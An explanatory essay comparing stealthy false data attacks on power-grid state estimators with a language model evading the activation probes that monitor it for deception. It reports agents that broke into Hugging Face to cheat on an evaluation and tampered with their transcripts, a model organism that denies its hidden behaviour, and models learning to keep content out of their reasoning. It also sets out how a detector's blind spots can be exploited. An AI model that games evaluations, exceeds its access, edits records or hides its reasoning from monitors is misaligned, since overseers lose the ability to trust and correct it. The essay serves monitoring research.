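# Could a language model evade activation monitors as stealthy attacks evade power-grid state estimators?

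## State estimators in power grids and activation monitors in language models

A state estimator is software that infers a power grid's condition from many noisy meter readings. An activation monitor is a detector that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text and looks for signs of things the model's words may not show, such as deception. Both are used to infer a hidden condition from indirect readings, possibly against an adversary who knows how those readings will be used.

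Power engineers have longer experience with adversaries who try to evade monitoring. Liu, Ning and Reiter first reported in 2009, and described in full in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), that false readings can pass the standard check if they agree with one another. Activation monitors are newer, and their adversary could be the language model itself. This raises the question of whether a model could evade its monitors much as a false data injection evades a state estimator, especially when the model recognises that someone is watching.

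### What a control room needs to know

A power grid connects generators to customers through lines and transformers, with more than one path by which power can reach a customer. Control-centre staff have to know whether every part of the grid is running within safe limits, and whether it would stay within them if something broke. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Ontario with about 50 million inhabitants and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Liu and colleagues cite this accidental blackout to show how much a grid failure can cost.

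State estimators use readings from meters at substations and other important points. The meters report voltages, the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus (a junction where lines, generators and loads meet), and the power flowing along individual lines. The readings go to the control centre, where a telemetry system called SCADA (Supervisory Control And Data Acquisition) stores them.

The staff want to know the state of the grid, meaning the size and angle of the voltage at every bus. The voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls in a wave, and the angle measures how far the wave at one bus is ahead of the wave at another. Differences in angle drive power along the lines, so an engineer who knows every voltage and angle can calculate every flow. The readings that Liu and colleagues list don't include angles, so the state estimator has to calculate them from those readings.

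It can do so because a grid has more meters than the estimate requires. A standard 300-bus test grid, on which Liu and colleagues ran simulations, has 1,122 meters. The surplus lets the estimator average out small errors and check readings against each other. If a meter at one end of a line reports 100 megawatts going in and a meter at the other end reports 60 coming out, at least one of them is wrong, since no healthy line loses that much. The residual test checks the whole grid at once by comparing the actual readings with those that the estimated state would produce. It raises an alarm when the gap is larger than ordinary meter noise explains.

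Operators then use the estimated state for contingency analysis. They work out what would go wrong if, for example, a generator failed, what they could do about it now, and what side effects that would have. They may decide to raise another generator's output in advance. A wrong estimate can therefore lead them to take the wrong precaution or none at all. How much harm follows is less clear. Liu and colleagues point out that it depends on how the control centre uses the estimate, and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

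### What an activation monitor reads

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, and most mean little on their own, but together they carry information about what the model is processing.

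A probe is a small classifier that extracts some of that information. To build one, researchers collect texts with known labels (an attack request or a harmless one, a lie or an honest answer), run them through the model, record the activations and fit the classifier to tell the two labels apart. The trained probe then turns the activations for any new text into a single score. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes this score as a weighted sum of the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one layer near the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

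Probes add very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. Kramár and colleagues' probes matched the accuracy of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already reported on the company's Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that their linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no additional computation.

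### Why developers want more than the model's own words

Probes are interesting for catching deception partly because most monitoring today reads text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe the common arrangement, in which one language model reviews another's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that see only actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that see the reasoning. But the model produces that text too, and researchers from several laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that it might not remain useful to monitors.

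Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. One is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same tests solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave explicit instructions in that test, so it did not measure how often a model would do this unprompted.

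Developers report the same trend in their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

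In at least one case outside the laboratory, models tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). This happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire sells tools for reading model internals, so it has a commercial interest in casting doubt on transcripts, but a monitor that relies on transcripts is unreliable if the monitored system can edit them.

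A harder case is a model whose text contains no clue. As a demonstration, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. This one always used the word "incidentally" when it answered physics questions. When a monitor asked about hidden goals, the model convincingly denied having any unless the monitor supplied a password. The habit is harmless, but a monitor that reads only the denials has no evidence of it.

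The FAR.AI team argue that the model's internals are a better place to look for deception. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex to one awkward question. But to deceive strategically, keeping a story consistent across many situations and lying only when it will not be caught, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing it. A probe could then detect that representation. This argument does not yet show that probes do detect deception, and the team name several ways it could fail: a linear probe can extract only what a weighted sum can express, the probe may learn the wrong feature in training, and a probe that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

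Laboratories already run probes in production. Google DeepMind has deployed them in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, a probe screens all traffic and passes whatever looks cyber-related to a separate language model, which helps decide what to block. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by users, so any success they have is only indirect evidence that probes can catch a deceptive model.

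### Scores, thresholds and errors

The residual test and the probe each produce a number, and someone has to choose a threshold, which is how large the number must be to set off an alarm. To see how this choice matters, suppose a detector scores nine answers from a language model. The five honest answers score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the four deceptive answers score 4, 6, 8 and 9.

| Threshold | Honest answers flagged | False-positive rate | Deceptive answers flagged | Recall |
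|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 7.5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that the detector flags, and recall is the share of deceptive answers that it flags. Some papers give the false-negative rate instead, which is one minus recall. A lower threshold flags more deceptive answers but also more honest ones. No threshold classifies every answer in this example correctly, because the honest answer with a score of 7 scores higher than two of the deceptive ones.

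AUROC measures how well the scores separate deceptive answers from honest ones across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, the deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

An AUROC of 0.85 does not show whether the detector is usable in practice. If a service produced a million answers a day, 100 of them deceptive, the detector with its threshold at 5.5 would catch about 75 of the deceptive answers and also flag about 200,000 honest ones. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. When the target is rare, a detector needs high recall at a very low false-positive rate, and its recall there can be poor even if its AUROC is high.

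This explains some of the choices developers make. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold to minimise a weighted mix of both kinds of error, with the most weight on false alarms on harmless requests. They also tried two thresholds. The probe alone decided cases with very high or very low scores, and a language model judged those in between, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. For Fable 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some benign work, because the model is more capable at cyberattacks than its predecessors.

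Grid engineers know roughly how noisy their meters are, so they can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and then calculate the threshold from it. Setting a threshold is harder for a probe's developers, who have no comparable theory of noise. They have to estimate the probe's error rates from examples, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on the quality of the examples.

### Faults and adversaries

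A broken meter's error doesn't depend on what the other meters read, so its reading usually conflicts with theirs. The classic remedy, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to discard the reading that fits worst, estimate the state again, and repeat until the test passes. By the 1980s, power engineers also had methods for handling several bad readings whose errors interact. These methods don't stop an attacker who knows the grid's current configuration and can alter enough readings, although Liu and colleagues concede that at first glance they seem to. Such an attacker chooses errors that will pass the test, whereas faulty meters, however many there are, produce errors unrelated to it.

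Monitors for language models have to deal with both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect, alongside unauthorised actions and strategies. Probes can also fail without being attacked. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they largely fixed this with a better design. Their changes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who adjust their prompts in response to the defence.

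A detector can therefore have excellent average accuracy but poor accuracy against an adversary. In the example of the nine answers, with the threshold at 5.5, someone who learned how the scoring works could reword the two most suspicious answers so that they were still deceptive but scored 2.5 and 3.5 instead of 8 and 9. Recall would drop from 75% to 25% and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.6, even though the detector itself is unchanged and would do as well as before on the original answers. If the answer that scored 6 were also brought below the threshold, the detector would catch no deception while still flagging one honest answer. This would be a stealthy attack in the sense that matters for both grids and models, because the detector would flag it no more often than it flags normal data.

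The adversary's access to the measurements also matters. An attacker on a grid is an outsider who must first gain access to the meters, many of which are in physically protected substations, or to the data on their way to the estimator. A user who tries to slip a request past the probes in Gemini or Claude controls the prompt but cannot change the activations directly. When the monitor is looking for deception by the model, the possible adversary is the model itself, which computes every activation the monitor reads.

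## Why the residual test misses false data that agree with each other

Power engineers were checking meter readings against one another decades before anyone published an attack on the check. Fred Schweppe and colleagues, whose 1970 papers helped bring state estimation to power grids, also proposed removing the worst-fitting reading and estimating again. *Bad data analysis for power system state estimation* (Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues, 1975) divided the job into four steps: assuming a structure for the grid, estimating its state, detecting bad data, and identifying which data are bad. It compared several methods for the last two steps, including adding up the squared residuals. That sum is still the basis of the chi-squared test, which *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes as the most widely deployed test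 of its kind. The test works well against a single faulty meter, but it fails against false data that agree with each other because it measures only how poorly the readings fit the estimate.

### How the test works

The simplest version of the test uses a linear model of the grid, which engineers call the DC power flow model. (The grid still runs on alternating current. The equations just resemble those of a direct-current circuit.) The model assumes that every voltage has its normal size, so the state consists only of the voltage angles. It also assumes that the power on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between the line's two ends. Every reading is then a weighted sum of the state variables, plus noise:

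z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the meter noise. H is the measurement matrix, a table with one row for each meter and one column for each state variable. Each entry shows how much that meter's reading changes when that state variable rises by one unit. Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

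Because m is larger than n, usually no choice of x fits all the noisy readings exactly. The estimator chooses the x that fits best. It squares the gap between each reading and the value that x implies, divides by that meter's noise variance so that accurate meters count for more, and makes the total as small as possible. This is the weighted least-squares estimate, and it has an exact formula:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

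W is a table with one over each meter's noise variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that two other common ways of choosing the best estimate give the same formula if the noise is normally distributed around zero.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. The test squares each entry, divides it by that meter's noise variance and adds the results to get a single score. If every meter is working and the noise is normal, this score follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of m − n independent squared standard normal variables. Fitting the n state variables to the m readings removes n degrees of freedom. An engineer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate sets the threshold at the value that the score exceeds 5% of the time when nothing is wrong.

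### An example with three meters

Suppose a substation sends power out along two lines, feeders A and B, which carry 30 and 20 megawatts. One meter measures A, another measures B, and a third measures their total, 50. Each meter has noise with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. For simplicity, the state variables are the two flows themselves. Three readings and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 3.84. The table leaves out the noise to make the effect of false readings easier to see.

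| Case | Readings (A, B, total) | Estimate (A, B) | Residual | Squared length | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings true | 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No |
| A false | 36, 20, 50 | 34, 18 | (2, 2, −2) | 12 | Yes |
| A and total false | 36, 20, 56 | 36, 20 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No |

In the second case, the feeder readings add up to 56 megawatts, but the third meter reads 50. The three meters are equally accurate, so the best fit assigns 2 megawatts of the 6-megawatt disagreement to each. The squared length of the residual is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is well over the threshold, so the alarm sounds.

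In the third case, two readings are false, but the three numbers add up, so the residual is zero and the alarm does not go off. The estimate of A is also worse. With one false reading, the two accurate meters held it down to 34. With two, it goes all the way to 36, an error of 6.

Real readings are noisy, so whether the alarm goes off is always a matter of chance. At the noise level assumed here, the single false reading would set it off about 93% of the time. The matching pair is a stealthy attack because it would set off the alarm only 5% of the time, exactly as often as unaltered readings do.

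The alarm in the second case doesn't show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. Finding it takes more redundancy. If feeder A had a second meter that correctly read 30, the best fit would put A at 32.4 and B at 18.8, and the false reading would have the largest residual, at 3.6. Removing it would leave three readings that agree perfectly. Because some meters' residuals vary more than others, engineers usually divide each residual by its own standard deviation before comparing them. They can also base the alarm on the largest of these normalised residuals instead of the total, which is useful on a big grid, where one bad reading may barely change a sum over a thousand meters. This test still misses the false data in the third case of the table, where every residual is zero.

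### Errors that the residual cannot show

Liu and colleagues proved the general result in 2009. Suppose someone adds a list of errors, a, to the readings, z. If a equals Hc for some list of numbers c, the residual does not change.

Replacing z with z + Hc in the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, because multiplying Hc by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW gives c. The new residual is therefore z + Hc − H(x̂ + c). The two Hc terms cancel, leaving the old residual, z − Hx̂. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones also pass, and the estimate is shifted by exactly c. The linear model doesn't limit the size of c.

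The errors of the form Hc make up the column space of H. Each column of H lists how much every meter reading would change if one state variable rose by one unit. In the example, the column for feeder A is (1, 0, 1), because an extra megawatt on A raises the readings for A and the total by one megawatt each and does not change the reading for B. The false data in the third case, (6, 0, 6), are six times that column, so they equal the changes that accurate meters would have shown if feeder A had really been carrying 36 megawatts.

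So the estimator is working correctly. Given readings of 36, 20 and 56, it should estimate flows of 36 and 20, because true readings could be exactly the same. The residual test measures only how much the readings disagree. Disagreement is a good sign of false data when the errors come from broken meters, but someone who chooses the errors can make false readings agree. Any detector that checks only whether its inputs agree would have the same weakness, on a grid or elsewhere.

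This also explains why the 1980s methods for interacting errors don't help. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods begin with the same check on the size of the residual and sort good readings from bad only if that check raises an alarm. The column-space result shows that the false data leave every entry of the residual unchanged, not only its overall size, so any test that uses only the residual gives the same result with or without them.

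Most errors fall between the two extremes in the table. Any error is the sum of a part inside the column space, which shifts the estimate, and a part at right angles to it, which appears in the residual. (If the meters differ in accuracy, right angles are measured after scaling each reading by its noise.) When A alone reads 6 too high, the error (6, 0, 0) is the sum of (4, −2, 2) and (2, 2, −2). The first part moves the estimate from 30 and 20 to 34 and 18, and makes up two thirds of the error by squared length. The second part is the residual in the table. An error can therefore set off the alarm even though most of it doesn't appear in the residual.

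Clements and Davis had already used this geometry in *Multiple Bad Data Detectability and Identifiability* (1986) to identify several bad readings at once. They checked whether the residual could have come from a given group of suspect meters. Power engineers also knew that certain mistakes about the grid's layout could escape detection. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work in 2009 and added that an attacker could deliberately produce errors the residual test misses, whereas a broken meter would produce them only by accident.

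Adding meters doesn't remove the blind spot. With m readings and n state variables, the readings can be wrong but still agree in n independent ways, and can disagree in m − n. On the 300-bus test grid, where H has 1,122 rows and 300 columns, those numbers are 300 and 822. A new meter adds a row to H but no column, so the readings can still be wrong together in n ways, though an attacker may have to falsify one more of them.

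False data don't have to agree perfectly. The threshold has to allow for ordinary noise, so false readings can disagree slightly and still pass. If the total in the example read 55 instead of 56, the squared length of the residual would be one third, still far below the threshold of 3.84. Liu and colleagues also analyzed errors that lie near the column space but not in it. These errors can mislead the estimator even when the available meters allow no perfectly consistent error. They can do so only by a limited amount, which grows with the tolerance that remains under the threshold.

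### How few readings have to be false

Liu and colleagues used simulations to investigate whether an attacker would have to falsify most of a grid's readings, as the three-meter example might suggest. They ran these on five standard test grids, with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses, from the IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers. The four smaller grids represent parts of a real network in the American Midwest in the early 1960s. The simulated meters measured the power entering each bus and the power flowing along each line, and the estimator used the linear model.

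Whether an attacker can introduce an undetectable error depends heavily on which meters they can alter. With 30% of the meters chosen at random, an attacker could do so in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid, but in only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. An attacker free to choose the meters could cause some undetectable error on any of the five grids by altering four meters.

An attacker needs more meters to produce a chosen error in a chosen voltage angle. On the 300-bus grid, 10 of the 1,122 meters were enough in most cases. The hardest angle required 27 meters if other angles could also be wrong, and somewhat under 40 if they all had to stay correct. Falsifying ten chosen angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters.

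These numbers are small because most entries of H are zero. A bus connects directly to only a few neighbours, so a change in its angle affects only the readings nearby. For the 300-bus grid, the column of H with the fewest nonzero entries has four, which correspond to the four meters in the result above. The minimum doesn't rise with the size of the grid because an attacker who falsifies the state of one small part of a large network has to alter only the meters in that part.

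The simulations show only how many readings must change for the false data to be consistent, not how hard it would be to change them or to learn H, both of which Liu and colleagues regard as serious obstacles. The researchers didn't need to test the false data on a real control room's software, because the theorem guarantees the result in a linear model. Real grids aren't linear, however, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

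### What changes in the nonlinear model

In the fuller AC model, the power on a line depends on the voltages at both ends and, if one ignores the line's resistance, on the sine of the angle between them. The sine is nearly a straight line for small angles. When the angle doubles from 10 to 20 degrees, the power rises by 97%, close to the linear model's prediction of 100%. When the angle doubles from 30 to 60 degrees, the power rises by only 73%. The AC model also limits how much power the line can carry, while the linear model does not.

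The equation for the readings becomes z = h(x) + e, where h is a set of nonlinear functions. A single formula no longer gives the estimate, so the software starts from a guess, treats the grid as linear near that guess, solves for a better one and repeats until the guesses converge. Sometimes they don't converge, and the software produces no estimate.

If false data fit the linear model exactly, they still fit the real physics only approximately, and the mismatch appears in the residual. Jin, Lavaei and Johansson (2018), in *Power Grid AC-Based State Estimation*, state that a residual test based on the AC model can easily detect such data. An earlier experiment suggests that detection isn't always easy. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tried false data on control-room software with a nonlinear estimator, connected to a simulated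 grid of 27 buses. They targeted the reading for one line with a nominal flow of 260 megawatts. When they falsified that reading alone, the software caught and removed it once the error exceeded 30 megawatts. When they falsified seven readings together, in proportions taken from the linear model, the software raised no bad-data alarm at errors of 50, 100 or 150 megawatts. At 200 megawatts, the estimator did not converge.

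The mismatch was small. When the error on the target line was 50 megawatts, the estimate differed from the false reading by 1 megawatt, and when the error was 150 megawatts, it differed by 2.3. Whether a mismatch of that size sets off an alarm depends on how sensitive the test is. The software in this experiment gave every meter the same weight regardless of its accuracy, and a test fitted to the actual noise of each meter might have detected the false data better. The experiment used one grid and one target line, so it shows that false data based on the linear model can pass a nonlinear test, but not how often they would.

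Contingency analysis, another part of the software, did react. It gave 2 warnings with uncorrupted data and 27 with the 150-megawatt error. The warnings wouldn't necessarily have helped the operators, because they indicated trouble on the grid, not false data. Teixeira and colleagues note that operators might have taken corrective action in response.

The AC model offers some protection. Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection*, identify strengths that come from the grid's physics and layout, such as buses where no power enters or leaves the grid. Engineers know without relying on a meter that the flows at such a bus must balance.

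But the residual test can still miss false data in a nonlinear grid. In Jin and colleagues' definition, which sets noise aside, false data a are stealthy if adding them to the readings h(x) for the true state x gives the readings for some other state x + c, so that h(x) + a = h(x + c). In a linear grid this reduces to a = Hc, the earlier result. The nonlinear condition is harder to satisfy because the a it requires depends on the grid's current state. But it can be satisfied, and false data that satisfy it leave no mismatch for the residual test to detect.

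Xiao and Weng turn this into a general statement about residual tests. Each possible set of readings is a point in a space with one dimension per meter. The sets that some state of the grid could produce form a curved surface, and the residual score is the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface, after scaling for meter noise. A test based on that distance can catch readings far from the surface but can't reliably distinguish false readings close to it from genuine ones. They stress that this limit follows from the shape of the surface, not from the choice of detector or how much a particular attacker knows.

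They checked the argument in simulations on six grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand records from Pittsburgh and meter noise of 2%. They compared the chi-squared test with a detector that learns from past data what consistent readings look like, both set to pass 95% of genuine readings. In one set of trials, with false data designed to stay near the surface, the chi-squared test passed 95.1% of the false data and the learned detector passed 96.9%. Tripling the size of the falsification lowered these figures to 92.4% and 94.6%, because the false data only approximated the surface and the approximation got worse with size. Even then, both detectors caught under 8% of the false data while flagging 5% of genuine data, which makes them close to useless.

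Xiao and Weng conclude that a better residual test can't overcome this limit and that grids need complementary checks that use something other than the size of the residual. Their conclusion applies only to detectors that check one set of readings at a time for physical consistency. A jump from 30 to 36 megawatts on feeder A may be physically consistent but still suspicious if nothing happened on the grid to cause it, and a detector that compares readings over time can use the jump as evidence.

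## What an attacker needs to stay hidden from a state estimator

The column-space result proves that false data of any size can pass a linear residual test. The proof assumes an attacker who already knows the measurement matrix and can alter the right readings, so it doesn't show that anyone could produce such data. Liu and colleagues call both requirements strong. A real attacker would also need the false readings to agree with everything else the control centre checks, and the resulting error to be useful.

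### Knowledge of the grid

False data have to match the measurement matrix that the estimator is using at that moment. The matrix depends on which equipment is in service. This changes often, and Liu and colleagues mention planned daily maintenance and unexpected outages as causes. Normally only the power companies' control centres have the current configuration, and the companies tightly restrict access to those centres.

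The three-meter substation shows what outdated knowledge costs an attacker. Feeders A and B carry 30 and 20 megawatts, and a third meter reads their total, 50. Suppose that engineers reroute half of feeder A's power past the third meter, which now reads 35. The estimator's matrix includes the change, but the attacker doesn't know about it. To make feeder A appear to carry 6 megawatts more, the attacker adds 6 to the reading for A and 6 to the third reading, which should have risen by only 3. With the same meter noise and threshold as before, the chance of an alarm depends on the size of the error:

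| Error added to both readings | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 3 MW | 17% |
| 6 MW | 52% |
| 12 MW | 98% |

With an up-to-date matrix, the chance would be 5% in every row. Outdated knowledge therefore still allows an attack, but it limits how large an error the attacker can introduce without much risk.

An attacker may need up-to-date knowledge of only one part of the grid. Teixeira and colleagues proved, for a linearised model, that false data stay undetectable after a change elsewhere on the grid. The change must not affect the line-flow readings that the attacker falsifies, or alter which readings depend on which state variables.

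In a nonlinear grid, false data have to fit the grid's current state to avoid the alarm. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review of detection methods, reports that an attacker who knows the estimated state can still do this.

Keeping the configuration secret gives only partial protection. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that a sophisticated attacker could learn enough about the matrix by monitoring the grid's readings. But this takes time, and the grid may change before the attacker has finished.

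### Control over enough readings

How many readings an attacker must control depends on whether the attacker can choose them. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 of the m readings can always construct some undetectable false data. The other n − 1 readings must stay unchanged, which puts n − 1 conditions on the n numbers that describe the shift in the estimate. Because there are fewer conditions than unknowns, some nonzero shift always satisfies them all.

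In the substation, m − n + 1 is 2, so an attacker who controls any two of the three meters can stay hidden. On the 300-bus test grid it is over 820 of the 1,122 meters, though a handful were enough in many of Liu and colleagues' simulations. The formula gives the number that guarantees success with any set of meters, even the least useful, but a few well-placed meters can be enough. A grid's exposure therefore depends more on which readings an attacker can reach than on how many.

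Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson (2010), in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, gave defenders a way to measure this exposure for each meter. A reading's security index is the smallest number of readings, including that one, that an attacker would have to falsify in order to change it without affecting the residual. In the substation, every reading has an index of 2. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the index with a grid of four buses and five readings:

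| Reading | Security index |
|---|---|
| Power entering the grid at bus 1 | 2 |
| Flow between buses 1 and 2, measured at bus 1 | 3 |
| Flow between buses 1 and 2, measured at bus 2 | 3 |
| Flow between buses 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Flow between buses 2 and 4 | 1 |

The last reading is the easiest to falsify without detection because no other meter provides information about that flow. The line between buses 1 and 2 has a meter at each end, and even if an attacker falsified both readings, a third reading would reveal it.

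A reading with plenty of backup can still have a low index. The estimator combines four of the five readings to estimate the power entering at bus 1, yet an attacker would have to falsify only two. Sandberg and colleagues looked for the same effect on a standard 14-bus grid with 54 readings, more than a real grid of that size would normally have. Their count of how many readings back each other up was a poor guide to how many an attacker would have to falsify.

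A second index measures the total change, in megawatts, that an attacker must make across all readings for each megawatt of error in the target. Unlike the first, it closely followed a similar measure of redundancy. Extra meters therefore tend to force an attacker to make larger changes, though not necessarily to many more readings. Larger changes still help the defender because, on a nonlinear grid, they are more likely to set off an alarm or stop the estimator from converging.

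*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) shows that calculating the first index is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The paper also identifies cases that can be solved efficiently, such as a grid where engineers have metered everything that the model covers.

The index also assumes that the attacker knows the measurement matrix and that every reading is equally hard to alter. But all the readings from a substation usually pass through a single device, called a remote terminal unit, on their way to the control centre. An intruder who controls that device can alter all of them, so a high index may give less protection than it appears to.

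### Agreement with everything else

An attacker who keeps the residual from raising an alarm must also pass other checks. The estimator has to converge, and the false readings have to stay within each line's physical flow limit and match any facts built into the software, such as which buses have no power entering or leaving the grid. Experienced operators may also spot anomalies that the software misses.

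Teixeira and colleagues tested some of these checks together in an experiment on control-room software. They changed the readings directly in the software's database, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to gain access to the meters. They assumed the attacker knew the grid's layout, the available meters and the facts built into the software. They computed the false data from a linear model that left out the grid's present state and the resistance of its lines.

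The largest error that passed was 150 megawatts. At 200 megawatts, the next size the researchers tried, the estimator stopped converging, so the limit for this attack lies between the two. The estimator gave no warning of false data at 200, and nonlinear estimators sometimes fail to converge even without an attack. But operators would at least know from the missing estimate that something was wrong.

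The seven false readings came from five of the grid's 14 substations. Together they changed by about 8 megawatts for every megawatt of error in the target. With a target error of 100 megawatts, one of the other readings rose from 40 to 314 megawatts. The bad-data test didn't flag this, but an operator might question an almost eightfold rise. The experiment tested only software, so it couldn't show whether an operator would have. It also used a static simulation of the grid, so it couldn't test checks that follow readings over time.

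In the same network, about a third of the readings had a security index of 3 or 4, another third had one between 6 and 10, and the rest had an index above 20 or an infinite one. An infinite index means that an attacker can't falsify the reading without contradicting something they can't alter, such as a fact built into the software. When Teixeira and colleagues recalculated the indices as if engineers had installed every possible meter, many rose, but no finite index became infinite, so the extra meters made the attack harder without ruling it out.

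### An effect worth having

A false estimate doesn't move any power by itself. It does physical harm only through what people or software do in response.

Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, simulated how false data could lead a control centre to overload a power line that looks safe on its operators' screens. After estimating the grid's state, a control centre can use software to choose generator outputs that meet demand at low cost while keeping every line within its limit. If the estimate is wrong, the software may choose outputs that overload a line. Liang and colleagues set this up as two nested problems. The inner one was the control centre's usual choice of generator outputs, and the outer one was the attacker's search for the false data that would cause the greatest real flow. They limited the size of the attack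 and how far demand could appear to shift from one place to another, because a large apparent shift would be suspicious. When they tested the attacks on a nonlinear model, some still overloaded lines with only moderate apparent shifts in demand.

An attacker may have aims other than physical damage. *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which an attacker profits from electricity markets by distorting the estimates that help set prices. It also notes that false data could hide line outages caused by a physical attack.

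The attacker's aim often conflicts with the need to stay hidden, because small errors attract little attention but may change nothing. In Teixeira and colleagues' experiment, a 50-megawatt error added no contingency warnings, while a 100-megawatt error raised the number of warnings from 2 to 10. Extra warnings might suit an attacker who wanted to provoke an unnecessary response, but they would be a problem for one trying to hide an overload.

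Teixeira and colleagues also point out that an attacker with the knowledge and access they assumed could probably find easier ways to attack the grid. This is a good reason to doubt that most attackers would choose stealthy false data first, although it applies less to those who care more about staying hidden than about causing immediate damage.

### Experiments and incidents

All of this evidence comes from proofs, simulated grids and software connected to a virtual grid. It includes no documented case of stealthy false data passing the state estimator's checks on a working grid.

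Attackers have broken into real grids. In their survey, Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite the 2015 BlackEnergy attack on Ukraine's power grid as an example of long reconnaissance, because the attackers spent months gathering operational details before they acted. Some attackers are therefore patient enough to study a grid closely, which bears on the first requirement, but the survey doesn't present the attack as a case of false readings misleading an estimator. Teixeira and colleagues mention reports of attacks on SCADA systems, which show that intruders can reach control systems but also don't show that they have used false readings to mislead an estimator.

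A successful stealthy attack would set off no more alarms than ordinary noise does, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that nobody has used one. The experiments show what could happen under their assumptions but give no basis for estimating how often such attacks occur.

### When the plant itself changes

In all the attacks described so far, the meter readings are false. An attacker could also interfere with the physical system, which control engineers call the plant, and leave the meters accurate. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) distinguishes state attacks, which affect the plant, from output attacks, which falsify its measurements.

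Suppose someone actually draws an extra 6 megawatts from feeder A in the original substation. The meters read 36, 20 and 56, as they did when two of them were false, and the residual is again zero. The estimate is now correct, but the test doesn't show that an attacker caused the change. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a monitor that checks each set of readings separately can't detect any state attack on a linear system, because the plant is always in some real state and accurate readings of a real state agree. A language model that hid its deception from a probe would resemble this case more than the case of false readings, since it would change the activations themselves and the probe would read them correctly.

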